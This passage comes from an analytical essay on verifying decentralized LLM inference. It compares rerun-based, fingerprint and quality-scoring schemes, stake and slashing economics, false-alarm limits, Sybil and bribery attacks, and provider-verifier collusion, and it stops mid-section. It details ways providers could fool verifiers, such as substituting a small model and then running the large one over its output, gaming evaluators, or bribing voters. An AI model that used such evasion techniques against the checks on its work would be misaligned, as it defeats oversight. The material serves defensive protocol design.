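The third assumption is that the vote reaches the right verdict. Zhang and Wang say that in most cases nodes only need to compare hashes. But two different hashes don't show which provider was honest, so somebody has to rerun the model. If all the nodes in a network of a thousand reran it, they would spend 1,000 to settle a dispute over a fine of 100. The protocol doesn't pay nodes for voting, so they have a reason to skip the rerun and guess how the others will vote. If most of them run the small model, they may even vote against the honest provider.

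Zhang and Wang accept that arbitration may be expensive, on the grounds that rational providers never need it. A faulty chip or a malicious provider could still start a dispute, and each dispute makes the client's prompt public. Few clients with medical or legal questions would accept that.

### Other ways to check a reply

Several other designs also rely on reruns. They differ in what the verifier compares and in who has to be honest.

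| Design | What the verifier compares | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Sampling | A hash of the whole answer | Two-thirds of the voting nodes |
| opML | A single disputed step | At least one party that checks and challenges |
| EigenAI | The whole answer, bit for bit | At least one party that reruns it |
| VeriLLM | A sample of the model's intermediate values, within a tolerance | Most of the network's verifiers |
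| TOPLOC | The largest intermediate values, within a tolerance | Whoever reruns the model |

opML, short for optimistic machine learning, accepts an answer unless somebody challenges it in time, and settles disputes by bisection. Zhang and Wang object that users rarely have grounds for a challenge, because the output of a slightly smaller model looks much like the real thing. The scheme then depends on verifiers who check without any particular suspicion, and they face the verifier's dilemma.

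Zhang and Wang calculate how often this would leave a client with a false answer. Suppose honest work costs 1 and earns 1.2, the fine is 150, and a verifier that exposes a false answer nets 100. In the mixed equilibrium, providers cheat on one query in 101 and verifiers miss nearly all the false answers, so 0.98% of all answers are false and go unchallenged. A client that sends 50 prompts a day would receive one roughly every two days. With the same reward and fine, and a provider that controls a tenth of the network, Proof of Sampling would have to audit 0.735% of queries to stop rational providers from cheating.

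This comparison assumes that cheaters working independently never produce matching results. It also favors Proof of Sampling because that protocol orders audits, while opML relies on volunteers. An opML network could also order random audits, then settle disputes by bisection instead of a vote.

EigenAI, which uses a single GPU architecture, and Proof of Sampling both need identical results from honest machines, but ordinary services don't provide them. When Cai and colleagues switched off random word choice and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, the replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

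*HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues, 2026) also relies on exact reruns, but a majority of the network's "master" nodes makes the final decision. New providers must wait until each result has been fully checked, while trusted ones can answer immediately. In tests of a prototype, the system detected every tampered record with no false alarms, shut out dishonest nodes within two rounds and promoted honest ones within five. These error rates apply to a standardized environment with fixed software and precision, so they don't show how well the system would work with a mix of chips.

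VeriLLM allows for differences between chips. The verifier reads the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass, which Wang and colleagues say takes about 1% as much computation as producing the reply. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and reply, so it gives 1% only when the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. For a 100-word summary of a 5,000-word document, it gives 98%.

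In VeriLLM, verifiers can't earn their pay by approving everything, because they also have to submit a random selection of the model's intermediate values. A smart contract compares these values using tolerances calibrated on real hardware. Providers and verifiers run on the same machines and receive requests in the same format, so a node can't identify which jobs are checks and do honest work only on those.

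In VeriLLM, a small, randomly drawn group of verifiers judges each reply. Colluding verifiers may form a majority of the group by chance. If 30% of all verifiers collude, they will hold at least three of five seats about 16% of the time. VeriLLM therefore allows one appeal to a newly drawn group. Both groups would have a dishonest majority only about 2.7% of the time, so colluders who win the first vote will usually lose the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that one appeal is enough to make honest voting the only equilibrium, provided that most verifiers in the network are honest.

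TOPLOC makes the provider commit to a fingerprint of its computation. According to Wang and colleagues, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer after every 32 tokens and compresses them about a thousandfold, to 258 bytes, so a thousand-token reply needs only about eight kilobytes. Wang and colleagues object that TOPLOC needs a trusted third party to rerun the model. But the fingerprint is only a way to compare two runs, so a network could combine it with randomly chosen verifiers and fines, as in Proof of Sampling. Comparing fingerprints would keep the network from fining providers for harmless rounding differences.

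Comparing intermediate values doesn't catch a provider that generates the reply with the small model and then runs the large model over it in a single pass, because the large model's intermediate values for that text would be genuine. In the opening example, a batch costs $6 on the large model and $1 on the small one. If a single pass costs 1% of a full run, this trick would cost about $1.06 a batch. To prevent it, the verifier must also check that the large model would have produced each of those words with the agreed seed.

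*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) limits the check to one part of the model. The provider records the values that pass between blocks of layers, along with their hashes. The client then picks a block and recomputes it in protected hardware. A provider that ran a different model would have to invent values for every block, so checking any one of them should expose it. If the provider altered only one block out of ten, a single check would miss the change nine times out of ten.

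### Paying for quality instead of execution

In Proof of Quality, small evaluator models score each reply, and the provider's payment depends on the score. The scheme doesn't check which model ran. Scoring takes much less computation than rerunning a large model, and works even if every provider uses different software.

*Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that pays a provider αQ − βK. Q is the average score from up to three evaluators and K is the provider's typical response time, both scaled from 0 to 1. The network sets α and β to balance quality against speed.

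Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. A provider earns 0.60 for running a large model with a score of 0.80 and the slowest response time. It earns 0.71 for running a small model with a score of 0.75 and a response time of 0.2, and the small model costs less to run. The provider therefore does better by substituting the small model, and it will not be fined for this in an audit. In the experiments, the largest models happened to be the most efficient, but they had only about three billion parameters.

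A client that only wants a good answer may be content with this, but a company that has tested a particular model for safety, or a researcher studying that model, needs replies from it.

A provider that knows which evaluators the network uses can also raise its score by generating several replies with a small model, scoring them all and sending the highest-scoring one. In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn that rational providers may optimize for the evaluator instead of the user when the two disagree.

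To measure how often this might matter, Tian and colleagues compared scores with a reference measure of quality for 2,000 replies. The best single evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the reference, where 1 is perfect agreement. A combined score that also considered features such as length, repetition and relevance reached only 0.51. The part meant to measure whether a reply fit the question had a correlation of −0.44, so it tended to favor worse replies. This correlation was strongly negative for question answering and slightly positive for summaries. After they removed the unreliable parts, the combined score did at least as well as the best single evaluator.

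Evaluators may be dishonest too. The 2025 scheme pays each evaluator more the closer its score is to the group's average, and deducts an amount for its response time. Suppose a reply deserves 4 out of 10, but two of the three evaluators have agreed with the provider to give it 10. The average is then 8, which is 4 points from the honest evaluator's score but only 2 from the dishonest ones', so the honest evaluator earns less. As with peer prediction, evaluators could also agree to send identical scores without doing any work.

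The 2026 paper reports that its corrected score works well with two defenses against malicious evaluators. One is to combine scores in a way that limits the effect of extreme values, and the other is to give more weight to evaluators that have earned trust. For example, if two honest evaluators each give a score of 4 and a dishonest one gives 10, the average is 6 but the median is 4. If two of the three are dishonest and give 10, however, the median is 10 and the honest evaluator looks untrustworthy.

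## How large must a stake be over many queries, when honest providers are sometimes flagged?

Most penalty schemes for inference compare the saving from cheating on one query with the expected fine for that query. But a provider may answer between ten thousand and a million queries before it leaves the network, and the same stake backs them all. If each fine takes a share of the remaining stake, later fines are smaller, while the saving from cheating stays the same. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that a stake large enough for one round may therefore be too small in the long run. They study restaking networks, in which ether that already helps to secure Ethereum also serves as a provider's deposit for another service.

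### When each fine takes a share of the stake

Let S be the stake, a the audit probability, and α the share of the remaining stake that the network takes when an audit catches a cheat. In a single round, cheating saves Δ and costs an average of aαS in fines, so honest work pays at least as well when

aαS ≥ Δ.

Suppose a provider handles one ten-dollar batch a day and could save $5 by running the small model. If a = 1% and α = 20%, it needs a stake of $2,500, because the first fine is then $500 and a 1% chance of losing $500 cancels out the $5 saving. That fine leaves a stake of $2,000, so the next fine is $400 and the average loss from cheating falls to $4 a day. Cheating now earns $1 a day more than honest work, and the advantage grows with every further fine.

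To compare whole careers, Shang and colleagues use δ, the present value of a dollar that the provider would earn in the next round. It is below 1 mainly because the provider may leave before then. At δ = 0.95, a provider stays for an average of about 20 rounds. The long-run condition follows in three steps:

1. A provider that always cheats saves Δ in every round, which is worth Δ/(1 − δ) in total.
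2. Its stake shrinks by an average factor of 1 − aα per round, so its fines are worth aαS/(1 − δ(1 − aα)) in total.
3. The fines are at least as large as the savings when aαS ≥ Δ(1 + δaα/(1 − δ)).

In the example, the extra requirement is 3.8%, which raises the stake from $2,500 to $2,595. Dividing both sides by aα shows where the extra $95 comes from:

S ≥ Δ/(aα) + δΔ/(1 − δ).

The first term is the one-round stake, and the second is the value of all future savings, which is 19 × $5 here. The gap is small in this example. With a stake of exactly $2,500, the provider would earn $80 in total from honest work and $3.66 more than that from constant cheating.

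Audits in this model never make mistakes. If an audit wrongly fined an honest provider with a stake of $2,595, its stake would fall to $2,076, and cheating would become more profitable than honesty unless the provider had to top up its stake.

### Three inference systems

Shang and colleagues apply their model to EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn, another inference network that relies on restaked ether. They conclude that all three pass the one-round test but fail the long-run test, and that cheating would raise a provider's income by 1.5% to 8%.

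The paper's figures are inconsistent. It estimates that 0.5–1.5% of providers leave each day, which implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995, but it uses 0.92 to 0.98. With its own exit rates, the extra stake in the example would be 13–39% instead of 3.8%. At δ = 0.95, the paper's formula gives a gain of 0.14–0.24% for Sertn, but the paper reports 1.5–2.5%. For settings like EigenAI's, with a saving of a quarter of the reward, the formula gives about 0.9%, but the paper reports 5.4–8.2%. The formula gives gains close to the published ones only if δ is near 0.995.

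A larger problem is that all these gains assume a stake that only just meets the one-round condition. Shang and colleagues put real stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward for a round. With the EigenAI-like settings, the long-run condition requires about 130 times the reward at δ = 0.95 and 175 times at δ = 0.995. For Sertn, it requires at most about 550 times. By the paper's numbers, providers in both systems already stake more than the long-run condition requires.

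The audit rates of 0.5–1% are also doubtful. *EigenAI* leaves audit rates and slashing fractions to a governance process, and its routine "light" audits can't impose fines unless somebody files a formal challenge. Wang and colleagues write that several verifiers check each job in VeriLLM, and the 1% in their paper is the cost of a check, not an audit rate.

The length of a round also greatly affects the stake. Shang and colleagues treat one day as one round, so at a = 1% a provider faces an audit about once in a hundred days. If it stays 20 days on average, it has a 17% chance of ever facing one. Suppose instead that the provider answers 1,000 queries a day and the network audits 1% of them. Each query saves it half a cent, so the one-round stake is $2.50. Future savings add about $97.50, which makes the long-run stake $100, forty times the one-round stake.

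That result also depends on the assumption that a provider with hardly any stake left keeps receiving full rewards. In the version with 1,000 queries, a provider that always cheats and starts with a $2.50 stake would have an average of 34 cents left after one day, yet in the model it still receives $10 worth of work a day. A network could expel any provider whose stake fell below a tenth of its original size. The cheat would reach that point after eleven fines, which would take about a day. It would have saved about $5.50 by then, but it would lose most of its stake and all its future profit of $4 a day.

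Shang and colleagues consider expulsion and find that it makes almost no difference, because expelling a provider would take 1,000 to 10,000 days with their daily rounds, while their providers stay for an average of 12 to 50 days. EigenCloud's *AI Beyond the Black Box* explains that Sertn already assigns tasks to providers that have staked enough to secure them, so a provider that had lost much of its stake would also lose access to valuable work. In Qazi's model, a provider can't work again until it has restored its full stake, so every offence carries the same fine and the one-round condition is sufficient.

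Collusion could raise the required stake by much more than the 3.8% in the example. If colluding verifiers carry out half of a provider's audits, only the other half deter cheating, and the long-run stake rises from $2,595 to $5,095. Shang and colleagues assume an honest verifier in their main analysis and address collusion in one sentence, by requiring a quorum of verifiers with at least one honest member. One honest verifier can't impose a fine alone if it needs several votes, but if one vote is enough, a single dishonest verifier can fine an honest provider. Verifiers have a motive to do this where they share in the fines, as they do in EigenAI. The paper's conclusion lists collusion as an open problem.

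### Suspicion, reputation and delayed withdrawal

To close the gap without taking the whole stake, Shang and colleagues propose three changes to the rules:

- **Audits respond to suspicion.** The network gives each provider a suspicion score based on unusual outputs, changes in response time or length, and disagreements with other providers. In the suggested settings, the audit rate starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point for each point of suspicion on a scale of 0 to 100. A cheat with a steady score of 45 would face audits 23.5% of the time.
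- **Fines respond to reputation.** The network estimates the probability that the provider is a cheat, starting at 5%. Each clean audit lowers the estimate, and a detected offence raises it to 100%. The fine ranges from 20% of the stake for a provider with a perfect reputation to 50% for a known cheat.
- **Withdrawals take time.** After a provider asks to leave, the part of its stake that the network can still seize shrinks evenly to zero over 200 rounds. A provider therefore can't cheat heavily and withdraw before an audit catches it.

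At δ = 0.95, the average provider in the model leaves after 20 days, but the suspicion score takes about 35 days to move halfway to a new level, and the withdrawal period lasts 200 days. If capital costs 10% a year and the provider can take out the money as the network releases it, the delay in withdrawing a $2,500 stake costs about $68, or 17 days of honest profit. VeriLLM also has a fixed waiting period, which gives the network time to settle disputes before it releases the stake.

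Under these rules, once the estimate reaches 100%, it stays there however many clean audits follow. An honest provider wrongly flagged once would therefore face fines of 50% for as long as it remained in the scheme. The proof that honest providers' reputations improve over time assumes that audits never flag them.

The suspicion score relies on similar assumptions. Shang and colleagues tested the signals on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In all nine pairs of a promised model and a cheaper substitute, suspicion rose with the share of substituted replies. But the prompts came from templates, and the theory assumes that honest work raises no suspicion. If a substitute matched the promised model on every signal, the audit rate would stay at its starting level.

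In their simulations, Shang and colleagues compared the new rules with two sets of fixed rules, one stricter than the other. The table shows how much more a cheating provider earned than an honest one.

| Cheating strategy | Stricter fixed rules | Weaker fixed rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats at the most profitable constant rate | 9.4% | 13.6% | 6.2% |
| Cheats, then withdraws | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.3% |
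| Cheats half the time | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

In the paper's headline result, cheating earns 31–54% less under the new rules than under the weaker fixed rules. Compared with the stricter fixed rules, the new rules cut the profit by 34% and 21% for the first two strategies, and do no better against a provider that cheats half the time.

This test puts the new rules at a disadvantage by design, because their fines start at 10% of the stake, while the fixed rules take 50% or 40%. When fines start at 20%, the most profitable constant rate of cheating earns 2.9% extra, and cheating before withdrawal earns roughly nothing. When they start at 30%, neither strategy is profitable. All these simulations use a starting audit rate of 20%. At a starting rate of 1%, the new rules reduce the necessary stake by only 7% at δ = 0.95 but by 43% at δ = 0.995.

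Qazi also uses reputation to make up for a limited stake, but does so by cutting the pay of providers that fail an audit. In one example, deterring cheating takes a penalty of 20, but the stake can't exceed 10. A provider that fails an audit loses all 10 and earns 10.53 less in the next round, which is worth 10 when discounted at δ = 0.95. If it passes this one-round probation, it returns to full pay. A longer probation at the same low pay would do less to deter providers already on it, because passing one round would not raise their pay. The threat works only if starting again under a new name costs at least as much as serving the probation.

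### Taking the whole stake

If the network takes the whole stake at the first offence and expels the provider, no smaller fines follow, so the one-round condition is enough. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, this rule left cheating providers 84–87% worse off than honest ones, whichever strategy they used. They explain that deployed systems take only part of the stake because audits of language models sometimes flag honest work. With a $2,500 stake and a profit of $4 a day, one such mistake would cost an honest provider 625 days of profit if the network took the whole stake.

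Full slashing, however, allows a smaller stake. At an audit rate of 1%, a stake of $500 is enough to deter a $5 saving. The fine for a first offence is then $500, the same as slashing 20% of a $2,500 stake. In Qazi's model, the smaller stake with full slashing is better because it locks up less capital. But an honest provider would still lose 125 days of profit to one false flag, and no choice of stake or slashing share protects it from an unreliable test.

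### How many false alarms a scheme can tolerate

Let d be the probability that an audit catches a cheat and φ the probability that it flags an honest provider. F now stands for everything that a flagged provider loses, including lost payments and later cuts in pay. A cheating provider loses an average of adF per job, and an honest one loses aφF. The scheme has to meet two conditions:

- Cheating must not pay, so aF(d − φ) ≥ Δ.
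- Honest work must not lose money, so R − C ≥ aφF.

If d is greater than φ, the first condition requires aF to be at least Δ/(d − φ). The second limits aF to (R − C)/φ. Both can hold only if the lower limit is no greater than the upper one, which means that

φΔ ≤ (R − C)(d − φ).

The audit rate and the fine both cancel out. If this condition fails, the client can't fix the scheme by changing either, because any change that deters cheats also drives out honest providers. It has to improve the test, make cheating less profitable or pay providers more. An honest provider's profit must be at least φΔ/(d − φ).

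The ten-dollar batch costs $6 to run honestly, and cheating saves $5 of that. Suppose an audit catches 95% of cheats and flags 1% of honest providers. Then φΔ is $0.05 and (R − C)(d − φ) is $3.76, so the condition holds. If 1% of batches are audited, any fine between $532 and $40,000 deters cheating and still leaves honest providers a profit. At $532, mistaken fines cost an honest provider an average of 5.3 cents a batch. But if competition pushed the price down to $6.05, the provider would earn only 5 cents a batch before fines, and no combination of audits and fines could both deter cheating and keep honest work profitable.

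The calculation uses averages, so it leaves out the risk to a cautious provider. A $532 fine equals the profit from 133 batches. Auditing 10% of batches and fining $53.20 has the same average effect with less risk, but the client pays for ten times as many audits.

The condition must also hold for every shortcut. Qazi defines a deterrence ratio, the gain from a shortcut divided by the increase in the chance of failing an audit, and shows that the shortcut with the highest ratio determines the necessary penalty. That shortcut may save the provider little. Suppose storing the model at slightly lower precision saves $1, but an audit catches it just 5% of the time. Its ratio is 1/0.04 = 25, compared with 5.3 for the small model. To deter it at an audit rate of 1%, the client needs a fine of $2,500, and an honest provider must make a profit of at least 25 cents.

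Appeals can reduce false alarms, and in VeriLLM a provider pays for an appeal only if it loses again. If mistakes were independent, a second test would reduce the false-alarm rate from, say, 1% to 0.01%. But if the provider failed because its chip rounds differently from the verifiers' chips, new verifiers with the same hardware as the first would probably repeat the mistake.

### Measured false-alarm rates

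The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what the verifier compares. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) designed a test for verifiers that know the random seed, described in *DiFR*. The verifier runs the finished reply through its own copy of the model, works out which token it would have chosen at each position, and measures how far the provider's choice scores below it. More than 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs. The verifier sets the pass mark using honest runs on trusted machines, so it can choose the false-alarm rate. The test separates a four-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

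EigenAI's developers compared results exactly and found no mismatch in 10,000 runs on H100 chips. If those runs were independent, the true mismatch rate is probably below 0.03%. But when they compared an A100 with an H100, the results never matched.

The table shows the smallest honest profit that each false-alarm rate allows, assuming that cheating saves $5 a batch and the test catches every cheat. It also includes the fingerprinting tool LLMmap and Model Equality Testing, a method that auditors used on commercial services.

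| Test | Honest runs flagged | Smallest honest profit per batch |
|---|---|---|
| *EigenAI*, same type of chip | 0 of 10,000 | Less than 0.2 cents |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 1%, set by the verifier | 5 cents |
| LLMmap, ordinary endpoints | 5 of 16 | $2.27 |
| LLMmap, mostly with added instructions | 19 of 30 | $8.64 |
| Model Equality Testing, mostly with added instructions | 29 of 30 | $145 |
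| *EigenAI*, A100 against H100 | All | No profit is enough |

Tests that rerun the computation can therefore support fines even when profits are small, if the verifier accounts for the provider's hardware. The black-box tests can't reliably support them. With the usual profit of $4 a batch, LLMmap would be accurate enough to support fines for ordinary endpoints, but not once honest providers added harmless instructions.

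A verifier can allow for different chips by including them all in the honest runs that set the pass mark, but then it may miss small deviations. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest A100 and H200 machines differed enough that the test struggled to detect a slight increase in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The test detected the change much more easily when both sides used the same H200 setup.

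A pass mark set too high flags honest providers unnecessarily. VeriLLM's off-chain check requires at least 80% of the values in one of its comparisons to be close. In a test of honest computation using an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, about 81% of 1,024 values were close. When the provider used a compressed version of the model, about 24% were. A lower pass mark would protect honest providers better and still catch that substitution, though it might miss milder ones.

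*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) may remove the need for a pass mark, because each output would either match the prediction exactly or fail. It reports exact predictions of the outputs of four types of Nvidia chip without special reproducible software, if the provider supplies some extra information with each output. An exact check can still flag an honest provider with faulty hardware. EigenAI's developers found mismatches caused by bad memory and fixed them by switching on error correction.

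## What if one owner runs several providers, or an outsider pays for a wrong answer?

Rewards for betrayal, including the Traitor's contract, can't turn two providers with the same owner against each other, because the owner who collects the bounty also pays the fine. In the ten-dollar batch game with a $6 bounty, an owner can run the small model once, submit the output under both names and keep $19, compared with $14 if it ran the large model once. If one of its providers exposed the other, the owner would pay for both models and the fine, and lose $1 overall.

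Belenkiy and colleagues calculate how often such an owner can cheat with no independent provider to contradict it. Let g now be the share of all providers that one owner or coalition controls. If the client picks m providers at random, the owner or coalition controls all of them with probability gᵐ.

| Share controlled | 2 providers per job | 3 providers | 5 providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
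| 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |

By comparing the inputs its machines receive, the coalition can recognize jobs that went only to them and cheat only on those, where no other provider will contradict it. The client can still catch it by auditing some of the matching answers. With R = 1, C = 0.8 and an audit rate of 1%, a fine of 39 per provider is enough to deter cheating in groups of two. This is about half the 79 needed for a single provider, because the audit fines both providers in the group.

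A coalition can also waste the client's time. One of its providers sends a wrong answer to force a recomputation, and the other members' rewards cover the fine. Suppose the coalition has a quarter of the providers, the client hires two providers per job, and the fine is 19 times the price. The coalition's income can then pay for a forced recomputation on at most one job in forty.

### Free identities

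The formula gives little assurance if the attacker can choose g. In a Sybil attack, one party registers under many names. If there are 100 honest providers, an attacker who registers 100 fake ones controls half the network, and one who registers 900 controls 90%. Proof of Sampling assumes the attacker's share is fixed, even though anyone may join.

The usual defence is to require a deposit for each identity. With deposits of $2,500, an attacker needs $250,000 to match 100 honest providers. But an attacker that escapes detection gets the deposits back, so at a 10% annual cost of capital, holding half the network for a month costs it only about $2,100. At the same rate, each honest provider pays $250 a year.

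Kleros, an online court that runs on Ethereum, draws jurors in proportion to the tokens they stake, so splitting a holding among several accounts gains nothing. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) explains that an attacker must stake as many tokens as the honest candidates to have a high chance of success. But a rich participant gets a large share of the draws without any fake names. According to Kleros' *Doges on Trial*, the largest depositor in a 2018 pilot held a median of 32% of the stake, and anyone with a majority could keep appealing until they won.

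Unlike a deposit, a registration fee is not refundable. Shang and colleagues consider using one to stop a provider with a ruined reputation from returning under a new name. The fee has to be weighed against the value of a clean record. Honest newcomers must also pay it, and it does little to stop an attacker who plans to keep each name for a long time, since a $100 fee spread over 10,000 jobs adds one cent to the cost of each job.

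Random assignment prevents an owner from pairing its own providers on purpose. Zhang and Wang draw the verifiers only after the provider has answered, so the provider can't know whom to approach beforehand. With random assignment, the client can't choose the nearest or cheapest provider, and it needs random numbers that nobody can manipulate. Manipulation is a real concern on a blockchain. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a working market for biasing Ethereum's random numbers.

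A client can instead hire only companies whose legal identity it knows, so that it can look up who owns them and sue them if they cheat. This shuts out anonymous providers with a spare GPU at home, and the checks take time and money. An owner may also hide behind shell companies, and two companies with different owners can still collude.

### When a wrong answer is valuable to somebody else

So far, providers have mostly cheated to save on computing. Suppose that a wrong answer is worth V to somebody, who is willing to pay the provider that much for it. Honest work then pays at least as well as sending a made-up wrong answer only if

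a(R + F) ≥ C + V.

With R = 1, C = 0.8, a = 0.01 and V = 1,000, the fine must be at least 100,079, compared with 79 when V is zero. For a job priced at 1, locking up a deposit of 100,079 for thirty days at 10% a year costs about 820.

Auditing more often doesn't help much either. With a fine of 99, a cheat would lose only 100 even if the client audited every job, which is a tenth of the bribe. Auditing before the client uses the answer works better, because it can also stop the outside payment. The condition becomes a(R + F) ≥ C + (1 − a)V, but the client would still have to audit 91% of its jobs.

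The designer usually doesn't know V. A client may know how much it would lose from a wrong answer, but not how much a competitor or thief would gain. The provider is often better informed, since it reads the prompts and can look for the rare job that somebody would pay to corrupt. With an audit rate of 1% and a fine of 99, the scheme fails if a wrong answer is worth more than 0.2 to an outsider.

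Prediction markets are one of the few cases in which a designer can estimate V. Traders buy positions on an event, and those who were right collect the money. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the possible gain from a false result using measures such as open interest, the value of all outstanding positions. Under its scheme, controlling the vote on the result must take at least that much stake, which the voters can lose. Bets placed elsewhere on the same event could still make the true V larger.

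The sums can be large. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) described a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace.

### One stake behind many jobs

In the example without an outside payment, a deposit of 79 deters cheating on one job. Suppose the same deposit backs 100 jobs at once, and the provider fakes them all before any audit. It saves 80. It has a 63% chance of losing the deposit, so on average it loses about 50 from the deposit and 1 in payments. Cheating therefore earns it about 29 more than honest work.

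To deter this, the shared deposit must be at least 125. That is still far less than 100 separate deposits of 79, but the client has to know how many jobs the deposit backs, because 1,000 jobs would require about 790. If an outsider also paid 1,000 for a wrong answer on each of the 100 jobs, the deposit would have to be about 158,000.

Restaking makes this harder to keep track of, because separate networks may rely on the same money. Suppose a provider has staked the same $1 million in three networks, and a false result in each is worth $600,000. The stake is larger than the possible gain in any one network, but the provider can attack all three at once, gaining $1.8 million and losing $1 million at most. Shang and colleagues leave this risk out of their analysis. Liu and colleagues address it within their own system by handling disputed markets in batches. They accept a batch only if the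 total stake behind it makes manipulation unprofitable.

### A bribe that nobody has to pay

Some networks settle disputes by a vote and reward those who vote with the majority. Voters are supposed to choose the truth because they expect everyone else to do so. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits Andrew Miller with a way to overturn such a vote for free.

Suppose 101 voters each earn P = $10 for voting with the majority. An attacker who wants a false answer to win uses a smart contract to promise $11 to everyone who votes for it, to be paid only if the true answer wins.

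| | Most others vote for the true answer | Most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | $10 | $0 |
| Vote for the false answer | $11 | $10 |

Voting for the false answer pays better whatever the others do. If all the voters are rational, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker only has to show that it could pay if the true answer won. In that case at most 50 people would have voted for the false one, so a fund of $550 is enough.

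Buterin discusses three replies:

- **Larger deposits.** Voters in the minority lose a deposit, and lose most of it when the vote is close. If the deposit is $1,000, the attacker has to promise more than $1,010 per vote and needs a fund of about $50,000. The attack still works for anyone with that much money.
- **Later rounds judge earlier ones.** Each round of voting decides who should have been paid in the round before, so the attacker has to corrupt all future rounds. But if it really pays for one round in the far future, voters in every earlier round can foresee the result and have a reason to go along with it.
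- **Coordinated voting.** If 51% vote for the truth and 49% for the false answer, the group collects both the reward and the bribes. But each voter earns more by always taking the bribe, so the agreement falls apart.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* describes another difficulty for the attacker. If someone else offers a similar bribe for the opposite answer, only the briber whose answer loses the vote has to pay.

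Deposits don't help once the attacker has a majority, because only the minority loses them. Buterin (2015) argues more generally, in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, that an attack costs nothing if the attacker is large enough to succeed. As a last resort against such an attacker, Kleros users can split the token into two versions and abandon the one that the attacker controls.

The attack works only when a scheme pays voters according to how others vote. Proof of Quality has this weakness where it pays evaluators for scores close to the group's average. Schemes in which a referee reruns a disputed step don't have it, because a bribed provider loses its deposit even if everyone else lied, and the briber would have to pay to cover that loss.

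Ordinary bribes may be cheap too. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* shows that spreading power among many small participants can lower the price of bribing them. For example, suppose a successful attack would cost 1,000 equal participants $1,000 each. If one participant's help raises the chance of success by one percentage point, helping costs that participant $10 on average, so a bribe of $11 is enough. Bribing all of them would take $11,000, although the attack would cost them $1 million in total. A large pool of small verifiers makes a random draw less likely to be full of colluders, but it may also make bribery cheaper.

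Researchers have written working contracts for bribing the validators that run Ethereum. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts* puts the smallest useful bribe at 0.09 ether, about $334, assuming validators accept any offer slightly above their normal reward.

### What voters did in practice

Kleros' 2018 pilot tested that assumption. Jurors decided whether images showed Doge, the Shiba Inu meme, and in several disputes a smart contract guaranteed them a P + epsilon bribe. Kleros counted 163 votes by jurors who could not lose by accepting the bribe, and only 33 of them, about 20%, were for the briber's answer. In one dispute, the false answer won the first two rounds. After a community member appealed, the false answer lost the third round, which had no bribe, by 14 votes to none.

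The jurors may have wanted the project to succeed, found the offer too complicated, or doubted that the contract would pay. Several said the bribes were too small. The 163 votes are also weaker evidence than 163 independent votes would be, because only 49 addresses had put down deposits, and most jurors who voted more than once on such cases either always took the bribe or never did. Larger sums might attract different jurors.

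The best-known disputed vote, which involved no known bribe, settled a bet on Polymarket, a prediction market that leaves disputed results to holders of a token called UMA. The March 2025 bet was on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April, and it had about $7 million in trading volume. Ukraine had not agreed, but the vote upheld a premature "yes". ForkLog reported that one holder had cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of all votes, through three accounts. The traders who lost got no refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

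It is unclear whether outside profit was the motive. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found that none of the participants seemed to have made much money. A quarter of the votes is too few to win alone, but *SoK* (2025) suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when they see large holders backing a false answer. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

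*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that UMA is meant to be protected because buying enough tokens to control the vote should cost more than an attacker could gain. But existing holders don't have to buy anything. *SoK* found that the 13 largest wallets had over 65% of the votes, enough to pass a result. Their tokens might lose value after a false result, but that loss isn't tied to the gain from a particular market, and a lower token price would make the next attack cheaper.

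Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who posts a bond appeal a suspicious vote to a trusted reviewer, who can slash the voters' stakes and compensate the traders.

### When the provider and its verifier work together

A verifier that finds a wrong answer can report it for a bounty or accept a bribe to keep quiet. In the earlier example, a provider that gets caught loses $60. If the verifier receives $40 of this, any bribe between $40 and $60 makes both the provider and the verifier better off.

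If the verifier receives the whole $60 fine, the provider can't gain by bribing it. But an owner who runs both the provider and the verifier can report itself and get all the money back. Such an owner loses only the part of the fine that the verifier doesn't receive. If cheating saves $5 and the client orders an audit of one batch in ten, that part must be at least $50, which limits the verifier's bounty to $10. At that bounty, a verifier whose check costs $6 has a reason to do it only if at least 60% of the batches are wrong.

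Approving a wrong answer must also be risky. The client could recheck 5% of the results the verifier approved and fine both parties for any mistake. For the owner's expected loss to be $50, the verifier would need a deposit of $940.

Designs differ in whether anyone else can discover the collusion:

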